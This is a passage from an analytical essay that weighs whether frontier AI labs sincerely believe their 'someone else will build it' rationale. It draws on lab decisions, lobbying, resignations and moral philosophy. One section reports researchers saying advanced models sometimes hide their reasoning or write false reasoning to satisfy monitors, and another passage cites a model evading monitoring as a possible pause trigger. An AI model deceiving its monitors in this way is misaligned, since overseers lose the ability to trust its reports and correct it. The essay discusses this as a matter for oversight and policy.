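It also says that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Those are good requirements, but its own statement doesn't yet meet them, and the word "expect" weakens the commitment further. The statement was meant to start a discussion, though, and Anthropic promised research and meetings to work out the details. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* observed that none of the machinery needed for such a pause existed.

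The company argues that it could stop immediately, but that stopping alone would only "change who the front-runner is", without creating the wider deliberation that the world lacks. This argument has some merit, since a rival close behind would soon take the lead, perhaps with weaker safeguards. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* similarly argues that a global, enforced pause could greatly reduce the risk, but that the effects would be more ambiguous if only the West stopped large training runs while chipmakers carried on. Developers could use the accumulated chips to catch up quickly when the pause ended.

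If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI might well take the lead. That would matter only if OpenAI were a worse front-runner, and OpenAI has just shown that it will sometimes slow down even when its competitors don't. Anthropic would have to argue that it is enough more careful than OpenAI to justify its own contribution to the race.

The front-runner argument is also weak when the danger is an accident. If a lab thinks its next training run might produce a system nobody can control, cancelling the run removes that danger, whatever its rivals do. They may create the same danger later, but the world will have gained time and perhaps a warning. Compton didn't argue that the risk of igniting the atmosphere was worth taking because German physicists might do it first.

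No leading lab has paused for long in order to start a wider discussion, so we don't know whether a pause by one lab would fail to start one. If the company that many people consider the most safety-conscious halted its largest training run and published its reasons, legislators would find that harder to ignore than an essay. The pause might still fail, just as Stalin might have ignored the example that Oppenheimer's committee wanted to set. But a lab could limit how far it fell behind by stopping for a fixed period, say three months, and announcing what it would need to see from others to extend the pause.

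A conditional promise can also take effect before everyone has joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and it never has because several have refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification only by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other countries, and it came into force in 1970 without France or China. A lab could sign a pledge that takes effect once, for example, three of the five leading developers have joined, with an outside body to decide whether they are complying.

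If too few sign, the lab needs a limit of its own, defined by a number or an observable event, such as a model evading its monitoring or independent reviewers rejecting a safety case. When a company says it would pause if everyone else did, legislators should ask what it would refuse to build even if nobody else stopped.

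## Compare what the lab does with the reason it gives

A lab seldom has to decide whether to stop, but it regularly decides what to release, whom to sell to, which laws to support and how much to show outsiders. If the standard argument is its real reason for building the technology, it should make some of these decisions differently from a company that talks about danger to attract attention or keep out competitors.

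The Manhattan Project shows how easy it is to misread such evidence. In May 1943 the committee that oversaw the project discussed where to use the first bomb and favoured a concentration of Japanese ships at Truk, in the Pacific. It preferred a Japanese target because German scientists would have learned more from a bomb that failed to explode. The choice therefore fits the fear of Germany that had started the work, even though it seems at odds with it. The project's pace in 1945 is better evidence. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that his laboratory never tried harder to speed up than after the German surrender, which the war with Japan can explain but a race against Germany can't.

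### What each motive would lead a lab to do

A lab that races only because it thinks it must would have much in common with one that talks about danger for publicity or to argue for rules that hurt its competitors, but the two should make these decisions differently.

| Decision | A lab that races because it must | A lab that uses danger for profit |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Supports limits that would slow it down too | Supports rules that its rivals find harder to meet |
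| Safety research | Pays for work that rivals can copy | Pays for work that customers notice |
| Dangerous models | Holds them back until a named safeguard is ready | Holds them back while the publicity lasts |
| A comfortable lead | Uses it to slow down | Widens it |
| Verification | Lets inspectors in first and helps pay for the tools | Calls for verification and waits |

Many of the actions that people cite as proof of a lab's good faith could come from a sincere lab or an insincere one. Noahpinion notes that in July 2026 the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic backed a letter in which employees of frontier labs asked for tools to slow automated AI development. Posting that support didn't require either company to give anything up.

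Spending on safety doesn't clearly reveal a lab's motives either. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports an OpenAI investor's view that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. Those researchers are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that cared only about money would therefore still have a reason to fund safety work.

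An action is useful evidence to the extent that it is more likely under one motive than under the other. In odds, the rule is

**odds after = odds before × (chance of the action if sincere ÷ chance of the action if commercial).**

Suppose a reader thinks a lab's motive is equally likely to be sincere or commercial. If a sincere lab would issue a public warning 95% of the time and a commercial one 80% of the time, a warning raises the chance of sincerity only from 50% to 54%. If a sincere lab would give up a large amount of revenue 40% of the time and a commercial one 10% of the time, giving it up raises the chance to 80%. These percentages are guesses, but to choose them the reader has to consider what the lab would have done if its motive were different.

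### Sales, models and inspectors

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned by Chinese groups, wherever those companies operate. Amodei has put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. Few companies give up that much without a serious reason, though Anthropic also benefited commercially, because a rival that can't use Claude can't easily train its own models on Claude's output. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic fears a Chinese lead but almost no evidence that it fears losing control of AI, since a company that wanted to win the race and had never worried about an accident would have done the same.

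Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Mythos Preview off general sale, given the model's unusual skill at hacking, is more relevant evidence. The company lost some sales, but the decision was also excellent advertising because it implied that Anthropic had a model too powerful to sell. The wait was short. Fable 5 was on general sale by 12 June, with extra safeguards that a sincere lab would have been waiting for. But if Anthropic refused a request to pause that release, as a government official said, its willingness to wait had limits. On balance, the episode is moderate evidence that Anthropic is sincere.

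Amodei's June proposal to let the government block unsafe models would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors. When the government blocked two of Anthropic's models that month, the company objected to the process but obeyed, and it continued to support the government's power to block models. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that meant the proposal.

Critics warn that the safety push behind such proposals has another motive, which is to sideline American companies that favour open-source models (Hallas, 2026, *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*). A testing law could do this, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded if it later fails a test. But open models trail the frontier by at least three months, so a law that covered only the most powerful models would reach Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first. A legislator could tell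 the motives apart by proposing that law, with an exemption for weaker open models, and seeing whether the labs still supported it.

Both labs have also agreed to outside inspection. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like an employee's. The company can't veto their reports, although it can insist on narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Inspectors who may publish bad news are a real risk for a company that is faking its concern, so these arrangements are among the better evidence that either lab is sincere, and somewhat better for Anthropic. The evidence would be stronger if the inspectors could halt a training run, and if both labs hadn't badly needed to restore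 trust after a summer of break-ins.

### Releases and the stock market

Sixteen days after Amodei's September call for a slower pace, rahulxyz (2026) complained in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that the labs had since released models that seemed to beat their own previous best, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A lab that thinks it must stay at the frontier has to release products to pay for its research, so frequent releases fit both motives. But the standard argument gives a lab much more reason to keep level with its rivals than to pull ahead of them. Amodei once said on a podcast that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than those of other organisations. Yet in 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and claimed that it surpassed GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

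This record is a reason to discount what labs promise about their own conduct, but not what they say their models can do. It doesn't support rahulxyz's conclusion that people should ignore whatever the labs say about risk, because a company may fail to act on a warning that is true, and its researchers have seen results that outsiders haven't.

Selling shares to the public is also weaker evidence than it looks, because frontier research costs so much that a sincere lab would need investors too. Anthropic was aiming at a valuation of close to $2 trillion when it planned its listing, and OpenAI is preparing one at more than $1 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). The more important effect comes after a listing, when a long pause would cut the share price within hours and reduce the value of every employee's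 stock.

A stock market listing does help anyone investigating a lab's motives. Nolan points out that companies must disclose their risks in the prospectus, and these may include existential ones. Securities law punishes misleading statements to investors, but no one checks a lab's essays that way. A reporter can compare the prospectus with the essays and ask about any danger that appears in one but not the other.

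Some critics think money explains even the calls for a slowdown. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest the real reason could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are spending their investors' money. In June, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called it "pretty convenient" for competitors to pause while Anthropic has billions of dollars coming in, since that revenue would continue.

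This explanation is plausible because a joint pause would save every lab money and preserve the current ranking. If a shortage of money were behind the calls, they should fade once the money arrived. Amodei repeated his call after Anthropic went public, promising that the company would not speed up training or deployment until it was confident in its models' safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. That counts a little against the explanation, though repeating a call takes little effort and a company can still need money after going public.

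### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former computer engineer, wrote the RAISE Act, one of the most far-reaching state laws on AI. According to Fortune (2026), it requires major AI companies to file reports on their safeguards against catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people. When Bores ran for Congress in 2026, the political group Leading the Future spent $7.6 million against him before the June primary. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers from trying to regulate the industry (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

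A requirement to file reports hardly slows anyone down. If OpenAI's leaders build dangerous technology only because less careful rivals would build it otherwise, they should welcome a law that makes those rivals write down their precautions. The campaign fits a commercial motive much better. It has the same flaw as the fisherman's opposition to a catch limit that would have bound every boat.

In OpenAI's defence, Brockman gave the money as an individual, and other donors contributed to the same group. Leading the Future also says that it supports regulation but wants Congress to lead, which is reasonable for a company facing fifty sets of state rules. But this argument works only if the people making it are also pressing Congress for a law with real limits. A director should ask which federal bill the company would support today.

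On the other side, groups that Anthropic partly funds spent more than $10 million to help Bores, and an Anthropic investor pledged another $3.5 million. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future called this an attempt to buy a seat. Anthropic's spending fits the standard argument, since Bores wants to regulate Anthropic too. It would also make sense for a company that already met most of the rules and expected its rivals to struggle with them.

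The totals are weak evidence of motive, because a company can spend the same sum to strengthen a bill or to weaken it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that groups favouring lighter regulation had spent $22 million on the year's elections and groups favouring safety rules nearly $28 million. In the first quarter, Anthropic spent $1.6 million lobbying the federal government and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Each sum was a record for the company but far below Meta's $7.1 million. A list of bills, with the company's position on each and when it took that position, would be more useful.

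For OpenAI, the comparison depends on the date. By October, Brockman had dropped a plan to give the group another $25 million, and the company had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Curi writes that it backed the California bill at the last minute. A company gives up much less by backing a bill that is already likely to pass than by backing it early. Sources close to the companies told her that executives now see some regulation as inevitable and focus on getting favourable rules.

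### Whether Pachocki can hold both beliefs

Apart from his argument about defence, Pachocki makes two claims in *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, that seem to conflict. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He also writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier".

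The two are compatible as beliefs, because one concerns speed and the other direction, and a lab could work towards automated research slowly. Pachocki also separates what OpenAI has to do to keep its place from what researchers ought to do together. He says he does not mean that greatly accelerating the field is "the right collective action".

The difficulty comes when "much longer" runs out. From then on, these three statements can't all be true:

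1. OpenAI's rivals are still scaling at maximum speed.
2. OpenAI is keeping up with them.
3. OpenAI is scaling responsibly, by its chief scientist's own standard.

If its rivals don't slow down, OpenAI has to give up either its place in the race or its standard. Pachocki chooses to give up the place, writing that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This makes the essay consistent, and it is a bolder promise than Anthropic's offer to pause if others do. But he doesn't give a date for "much longer" or a test for "as needed", so OpenAI could keep up with its rivals indefinitely and still say that it was not yet time to stop scaling.

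A Chinese commentary from Guancha argues that anyone who says both "I must be fastest" and "everyone should slow down" will carry out only the first half. But Pachocki claims a place at the frontier rather than first place, and OpenAI had just held back its largest training run for weeks. Still, the commentary is right that a lab can speed up on its own, while a general slowdown needs everyone else to take part. It adds that a slowdown would keep China behind permanently, and that audits and mandatory standards would legally entrench today's ranking. It advises China to keep its own pace. Foreign rivals will tend to read even a sincere warning this way until they see the speaker give something up.

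OpenAI also announced that day that AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of research for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*), which makes its conduct harder to reconcile with the essay. The number of experiments per researcher had reached its highest level in mid-August, while the largest training run was still on hold (Fortune, 2026). So OpenAI slowed one part of its work while its automation of research kept growing. Some of those experiments may have been safety work, and OpenAI could clarify this by publishing what share were.

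The company can't claim that it has no choice about what it builds, because it stressed in the same announcement that people still set its research priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Pachocki, for example, thinks OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research, but it gives this less priority because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent. The company plans to build an automated researcher and use it on the alignment problem. If that is the reason for building it, most of its running time should go to alignment, and a board could ask for a monthly count of those hours.

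He has since gone further and proposed industry-wide limits on development, which Altman called the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Because endorsing a proposal is easy, drafting a law that would have stopped one of OpenAI's own recent training runs would be much better evidence that the company wants such limits.

### Coxon leaves Anthropic

A day or two after Pachocki's essay appeared, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He had joined Anthropic four months earlier, partly because of its reputation for taking safety seriously. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

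Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. People at Anthropic understood the stakes very well, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He called accepting this race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat system). He argued that anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry should first be extraordinarily confident that there is no better path.

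This is Coxon's account of the standard argument, which he heard as an insider and stopped believing. He thinks Anthropic's stated reason is its real reason, but that it isn't good enough.

His own interests deserve the same scrutiny as the labs'. Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months, and he left after four. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that he still owns shares in OpenAI, which might benefit from Anthropic's embarrassment. But he attacked OpenAI too, and the remedy he suggests would hurt both companies, so a financial motive is very unlikely.

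His evidence is more limited than the headlines suggested. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about the future, because people under pressure to race have to "cut corners". A director should therefore treat his resignation as an informed prediction about the effects of competition, and look elsewhere for evidence that Anthropic has already broken its own rules.

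Coxon thought that events such as the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements on pace between American labs more achievable, but he doubted that such agreements would be enough to prevent a global race. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes him as writing that stopping one might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Anthropic had by then said that it would slow down if others verifiably did, so the two agree on coordination but differ on what to do in the meantime. Coxon asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

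Two colleagues who kept their jobs supported him in public. Evan Hubinger confirmed that staff believe AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads a model oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that employees' concern increases with seniority. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. His statement is valuable because labs usually mention only the fear of competitors, and because it was against his interest to make it.

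Others used the resignation for their own purposes. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sceptics continued to say that talk of extinction was a way to make the products seem all-powerful, which Coxon had denied in his first posts. On 12 September Amodei published his call for a slower pace, in which he wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all" (quoted in CP24's *Anthropic CEO calls for ‘pacing the frontier’ of AI race*, 2026). Donald Trump called the idea of a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China.

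Amodei's phrase "if at all" leaves open the possibility that nobody should do what his company is doing. He published the essay within a week of the resignation, but he may have started writing it well before then, so the dates don't prove that Coxon influenced him.

### Staff against management

By November the disagreement had spread. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be sold safely. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers told her that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

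Staff at both companies feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the dangers were. This seems to conflict with Marks's statement in September that senior people worry more. Both may be right, since senior researchers are not the same people as executives, and an executive may worry sincerely about extinction in general while underestimating the danger of a model due out next month.

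Mills's sources were anonymous, and unhappy people talk to reporters more readily than contented ones, so we can't tell from her reporting what share of the staff agrees. The companies did not deny that the debate was happening. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

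The remark about internal models is correct, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so withholding a model from sale, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, addresses misuse by customers but doesn't reduce the danger of losing control. A lab's training decisions are the evidence of how it treats that danger, and outsiders see very few of them.

Staff have more power than Rotblat's colleagues had at Los Alamos. Researchers say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers, and Curi reports that they also complicated Anthropic's attempt to settle its dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI says it changed its policies because of what it sees in its own technology. In October it fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and outsiders can't tell whether that was an ordinary security measure or a warning to other staff.

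If a company makes its better decisions because of staff pressure, those decisions are weak evidence about its leaders. They also last only as long as the employees who pressed for them stay and remain hard to replace. A lab that is automating its research is working to make those employees easier to replace.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that Anthropic's leaders sincerely fear the technology and would slow down if they could do so without handing the lead to somebody worse. This explains why the company gave up sales in China, let in inspectors it can't veto and paid to support a candidate who wants to regulate it, and why people like Marks stay. It is a weaker explanation for decisions that rivals didn't force, such as claiming in 2024 to have the best model on the market.

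**Motivated reasoning.** People can be sincere and still examine an argument less carefully when they want it to be true. The sign is that they settle doubtful questions in the same direction each time. Coxon said it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help justify pushing ahead. Anthropic's current scaling policy fits this pattern because it resolves doubt about competitors in favour of continuing. OpenAI's decision to slow Astra in August is a counterexample.

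If **commercial interest** explains the warnings, they are mainly a means of raising money, winning customers or shaping the law. This is the simplest explanation for why OpenAI's president and investors spent money against Bores, and why the company came round to auditing late. It is a poor explanation of the staff's behaviour, because a marketing campaign does not usually lead an employee to give up his shares, or two dozen insiders to tell a reporter that the next product is too dangerous to sell.

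Anthropic's record best fits sincere belief mixed with a good deal of motivated reasoning. OpenAI's record is more mixed, and it improved during 2026 under pressure from accidents and its own researchers. A company contains founders, investors and thousands of employees, so there is no reason to expect one motive to explain everything it does.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If leaders are sincere but trapped, a law that binds every lab gives them what they want. If they are reasoning towards the answer that suits them, a law helps only when somebody outside the company decides whether the law's conditions apply. If the lab is purely commercial, legislators would need penalties larger than the profit from breaking the rules, and should expect the lab to try hard to shape the law's definitions in its favour.

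### Count each decision once

Supporters cite the withholding of Mythos Preview as proof of restraint, and critics cite it as a publicity stunt. A reader learns nothing by counting it equally for both sides, and assumes the answer by simply picking one. A better approach is to estimate how likely a sincere lab and a commercial lab would each have been to withhold the model. If a sincere lab would have done so 60% of the time, and a commercial lab, tempted by the publicity, 30% of the time, then the decision doubles the odds that the lab is sincere. The 30% already accounts for the publicity, so a critic can't use it to discount the decision again.

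The later release of Fable 5 was a separate decision and needs its own estimates. Anthropic's decision to build Mythos gets no entry, because either kind of lab would have built it. That decision is relevant to the argument about whether building is right.

Readers make a similar mistake when they count repeated reports as independent evidence. The New Voice of Ukraine retold Mills's findings two days after she published them, which brought them more readers without adding support. Hubinger and Marks add some support to Coxon's account, since each risked his own position, but all three worked at the same company and had probably seen many of the same results. If five reports each seem to double the odds, a reader who starts at 50% and treats them as independent will end at 97%. If all five go back to one event, the odds should double only once, to 67%.

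Writing the estimates down before the lab acts also helps. Some critics treat every release as reckless and every delay as marketing, while some employees treat every acceleration as necessary and every delay as proof of care, so nothing the lab does could show either group that it was wrong. Before OpenAI finishes the model it began training on 28 August, a reporter could record what a sincere lab would do with it, what a commercial one would do, and how long each would wait.

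## Ask what could still be wrong if the sum comes out well

Suppose a lab passes all the earlier tests. Its rivals would build the technology almost as soon if the lab stayed out, it is more careful than they are, and its entry into the race lowers the total risk. Many people would still think it wrong to build something that might kill everyone. Philosophers were arguing about choices like this half a century ago.

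### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams described one such choice in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the post will go to someone who has no scruples and would probably push the research harder.

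A consequentialist, who judges an act only by its results, will tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong because it makes George as responsible for what he could have prevented the other chemist from doing as for what he does himself. Williams wanted to allow for the ordinary idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does".

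George's opposition to these weapons may also be one of the commitments he has built his life around. If he has to drop it whenever someone else's plans change the calculation, those plans determine how he lives. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and his deepest convictions.

Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In his other example, soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim, a traveller, shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably accept, though he denied that this was obvious.

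A lab that says it takes part to save lives would rather be compared to Jim than to George. But the captives are begging Jim to accept, whereas no lab has asked the people it puts at risk. Jim also knows what will happen if he refuses. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams confined the problem to choices where the result of refusing is certain beyond reasonable doubt. He accepted that the more horrible an act is, the surer one must be that it will produce the good result. A lab can only forecast what several companies will do over several years.

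A consequentialist would object that George keeps his hands clean while other people suffer for it. His children do without, and more people may die if the keener chemist finishes a weapon sooner. Williams replied that this charge of self-indulgence fits only someone who cares more about being good than about the people affected, and George may simply be thinking about the weapons. He added that a consequentialist can be self-indulgent too, if he is motivated by an image of himself as a benefactor. The founders of a lab should take that possibility seriously, because it is flattering for them to believe that the world is safer with them in the race.

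George's case gives critics of the labs only limited support. The argument from integrity concerns a person's own commitments, and someone who has wanted for years to build safe AI doesn't betray them by joining a lab. The argument is strongest for an employee who thinks nobody should build the technology but helps build it anyway. Some employees do see a likeness to weapons work. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders recalls that during three years of alignment work at OpenAI he sometimes dreamed about what would have happened if he had been a nuclear physicist.

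Another difference counts against the labs. George would do good by working slowly, but a frontier lab has to work about as fast as its rivals to keep the position its argument depends on. It is more like a George who promises to develop the weapons as quickly as the keener chemist would, but store them more safely.

### A bean from every plate

George's colleague relies on an excuse that the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined two years later in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover, 1975). Glover was defending consequentialism, so he couldn't dismiss the excuse just by calling the work wrong. But he noticed that it would also excuse hired killers and police torturers, since someone else is always willing to do those jobs.

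He separated the claim that an act makes only a small difference from the claim that it makes none. To test the first claim, he imagined 100 bandits who raid a village at lunchtime and each take the meal of one of the 100 villagers. A week later the bandits feel uneasy about doing it again, until one suggests that each of them take a single bean from every plate. Each plate holds 100 beans, and no villager could notice the loss of one. The villagers again lose all 10,000 beans, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (original wording, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

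Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it, even if that share is too small to notice by itself. He made an exception for outcomes with a sharp cut-off, such as an election, where an extra vote for a candidate who is already winning changes nothing.

Researchers' daily work affects both the chance of an AI catastrophe and how soon dangerous systems arrive. These are matters of degree, even though a catastrophe, like an election win, either happens or doesn't. Suppose a lab's capability work adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, and 2,000 researchers contribute equally. One point amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so each researcher's share is 40,000.

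A researcher may reply that if she left, someone just as able would take her job, so her work makes no difference. The bandit example doesn't refute this. But a replacement who would do the same harm may well do the same good, so she can't treat herself as replaceable only when she counts the harm. An alignment researcher with rare skills may have a strong case for staying, but a capability researcher whom the lab could replace in a week needs some other reason to stay.

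Glover thought the best answer to "someone else will do it" was to point to side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for more useful research, which her replacement might never have done. Her refusal may make colleagues think less of weapons work, and she can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also considered a scientist who takes the job and works as slowly as she can without being fired, but he feared that constant pretence at work would spread to the rest of her life.

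Some side effects reinforce themselves, as when people abandon a currency because others are abandoning it. Glover called these effects spirals. Resignations might work in the same way, since Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic prompted two colleagues to speak up. The benefits of resigning can also come much later. Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos didn't delay the bomb, but he later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, a forum for nuclear arms control.

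Glover admitted that side effects don't always settle the matter. A scientist with little influence, a large family and no other offer might be right to take the weapons job. Glover had limited sympathy for people who would refuse even then, on what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, that evil may come into the world, but not through me. He would see an admirable trait with too strong a hold on Jim if Jim said he couldn't bring himself to shoot, but would find him selfish if he said he had read Bernard Williams and had to preserve his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives.

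These excuses are weaker for a lab than for a researcher. Only a handful of labs work at the frontier, so each one's share of the danger is substantial. And a lab that says its participation makes the world safer can't also claim that it makes no difference.

### Putting people at risk without asking them

Unlike a lab's customers, who accept its terms of service, the other people whose lives depend on its systems haven't agreed to anything, and many have never heard of the company. Even if the lab lowers their risk, they might object that it had no right to decide for them.

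The lab can reply that nobody could get the consent of eight billion people, and that we don't normally demand it. Airlines, for example, fly over houses without asking the people inside. But the risk of a crash hitting them is tiny, and airlines operate under laws that voters can change. A frontier lab imposes a risk that its own leaders consider large, and it operates under few binding limits.

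The lab could also say that it is reducing a risk that others impose. The earlier worked example shows how far this is true. The lab had a 30% chance of winning the race, and the risk was 12% if it won and 19% if a rival did.

| Source of the risk | If the lab stays out | If the lab joins |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's system | 20 points | 13.3 points |
| The lab's own system | 0 | 3.6 points |
| Haste that the lab's entry causes | 0 | 2 points |
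| Total | 20 points | 18.9 points |

The lab removes 6.7 percentage points of risk that others would have imposed and adds 5.6 of its own. With eight billion people alive, it would prevent 536 million expected deaths and cause 448 million. A consequentialist looks only at the difference, which is 88 million fewer expected deaths. Someone who thinks it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one will want a wider margin. In this example, the plan fails for anyone who gives the deaths the lab causes at least about 20% more weight than the deaths it prevents.

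A lab that wants credit for improving its rivals' behaviour also has to accept blame for making it worse. The lab might object that its rivals choose to hurry, so the two points for haste are their responsibility. Williams's idea of special responsibility gives that objection some support, but it also weakens the lab's duty to prevent what its rivals would otherwise do, which was its reason for joining the race.

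Another way to separate the two descriptions is to imagine that every rival closed tomorrow. An inspector who checks other companies' models would have no work left, because all she did was reduce risks that others imposed, but a lab that kept building would still endanger everyone. By this test, an alignment team that publishes methods for others to use is reducing risk, while a capability team at the same lab is imposing it. An employee should therefore apply the test to her own job as well as to the company.

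The best defence of imposing the risk is that the same people bear it either way. When a surgeon kills one healthy person to give organs to five patients, the victim loses everything and others gain. But if the lab's figures are right, each person's own chance of dying falls from 20% to 18.9%. Someone who wanted only to survive, and had to choose between those two risks, would choose the lower one.

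That is a serious argument, but it assumes there are only two options. Most people offered a choice between a 20% and an 18.9% risk would ask for a world in which nobody ran such a risk, and a lab that helps keep the race going also helps prevent that world. The bargain is also worse for some people than for others. An 85-year-old might not live to see a rival's system, so a lab that makes powerful AI arrive sooner could expose her to a danger she would have escaped, though she might also gain a cure. And the people in this imaginary choice accept figures from a lab that stands to profit.

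Public officials have a better claim than a lab's chief executive to take risks on other people's behalf. In his later essay, Williams treated political decisions differently, partly because citizens expect a politician to achieve results for them and the relationship can involve trust. A chief executive has no such relationship with the public. An elected government would come closer to having consent, although people in other countries couldn't vote for it.

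A lab that takes consent seriously should therefore want a public authority to decide whether it may go ahead. Anthropic's proposal to let the government block unsafe models is a step towards this. Publishing warnings helps too, because people can't consent to a danger they don't know about. But asking for consent also means being prepared to stop if the answer is no, even when the lab's own calculation favours continuing.

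### If every careful lab did the same

Many people first respond to "someone else will do it" by asking what would happen if everyone reasoned like that. The labs' principle is roughly that a group may build a dangerous technology if it believes it will be more careful than its rivals. In the earlier example, all four groups of founders acted on this principle in good conscience, and together they made everyone less safe.

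This test of generality is whether the lab could accept other groups acting for the same reason, even if none of them do. It is separate from a prediction of what rivals will do, which the lab has already counted in its estimate of the harm from haste. If a lab could join the race in complete secrecy, no rival would react and the harm from haste would shrink, perhaps to nothing, but the lab would still be claiming a permission that it would refuse to an equally confident competitor.

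The lab may answer that its principle is narrower and permits only the lab that really is the safest to build. Glover discusses a general version of this reply, which he credits to the philosopher David Lyons. To apply the test fairly to the weapons scientist, we should ask what would happen if chemical weapons were made by every scientist who knew that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job, not by every scientist. Lyons argued that once the description of the act includes everything relevant, the test gives the same answer as asking about the consequences of the single act. Glover agreed that this was a serious problem, and advised forgetting the test until somebody found a version that avoided it without making matters worse.

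However, labs can't follow the narrower principle without knowing which of them is the safest, and each tends to name itself. Several labs could follow a principle that left the question to independent reviewers, who would compare a lab with the developer it was likely to displace. A lab that accepted the reviewers' judgment in place of its own would have a good answer to the test.

Disarmament is a harder case for the test. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Deontological Bars?*, the blogger Scott Alexander looks for rules that hold even when breaking them seems to do good. He points out that the world would be better if every country abolished its army, but it would be disastrous for Ukraine to do so alone. He therefore suggests that we shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the rule has broken down so badly that an enemy would take advantage of us for keeping it. He doesn't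 think this exception lets him spread falsehoods on his blog just because other bloggers do, since he wouldn't necessarily lose to them by staying honest.

He finds that people who support the least irresponsible lab break no such rule, because many companies and tens of thousands of employees are already racing. He admits the uncomfortable result that the same reasoning would let someone take a job as a concentration camp guard if they expected to be slightly less brutal than the average guard.

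The exception may be too generous to the labs. If Ukraine disarmed alone, the people its army exists to protect would suffer. If a lab drops out of the race, its shareholders lose first. The public loses only to the extent that the lab's replacement is more dangerous. So the exception can help a lab whose safety advantage is large and well supported, but not one that is mainly afraid of losing its place.

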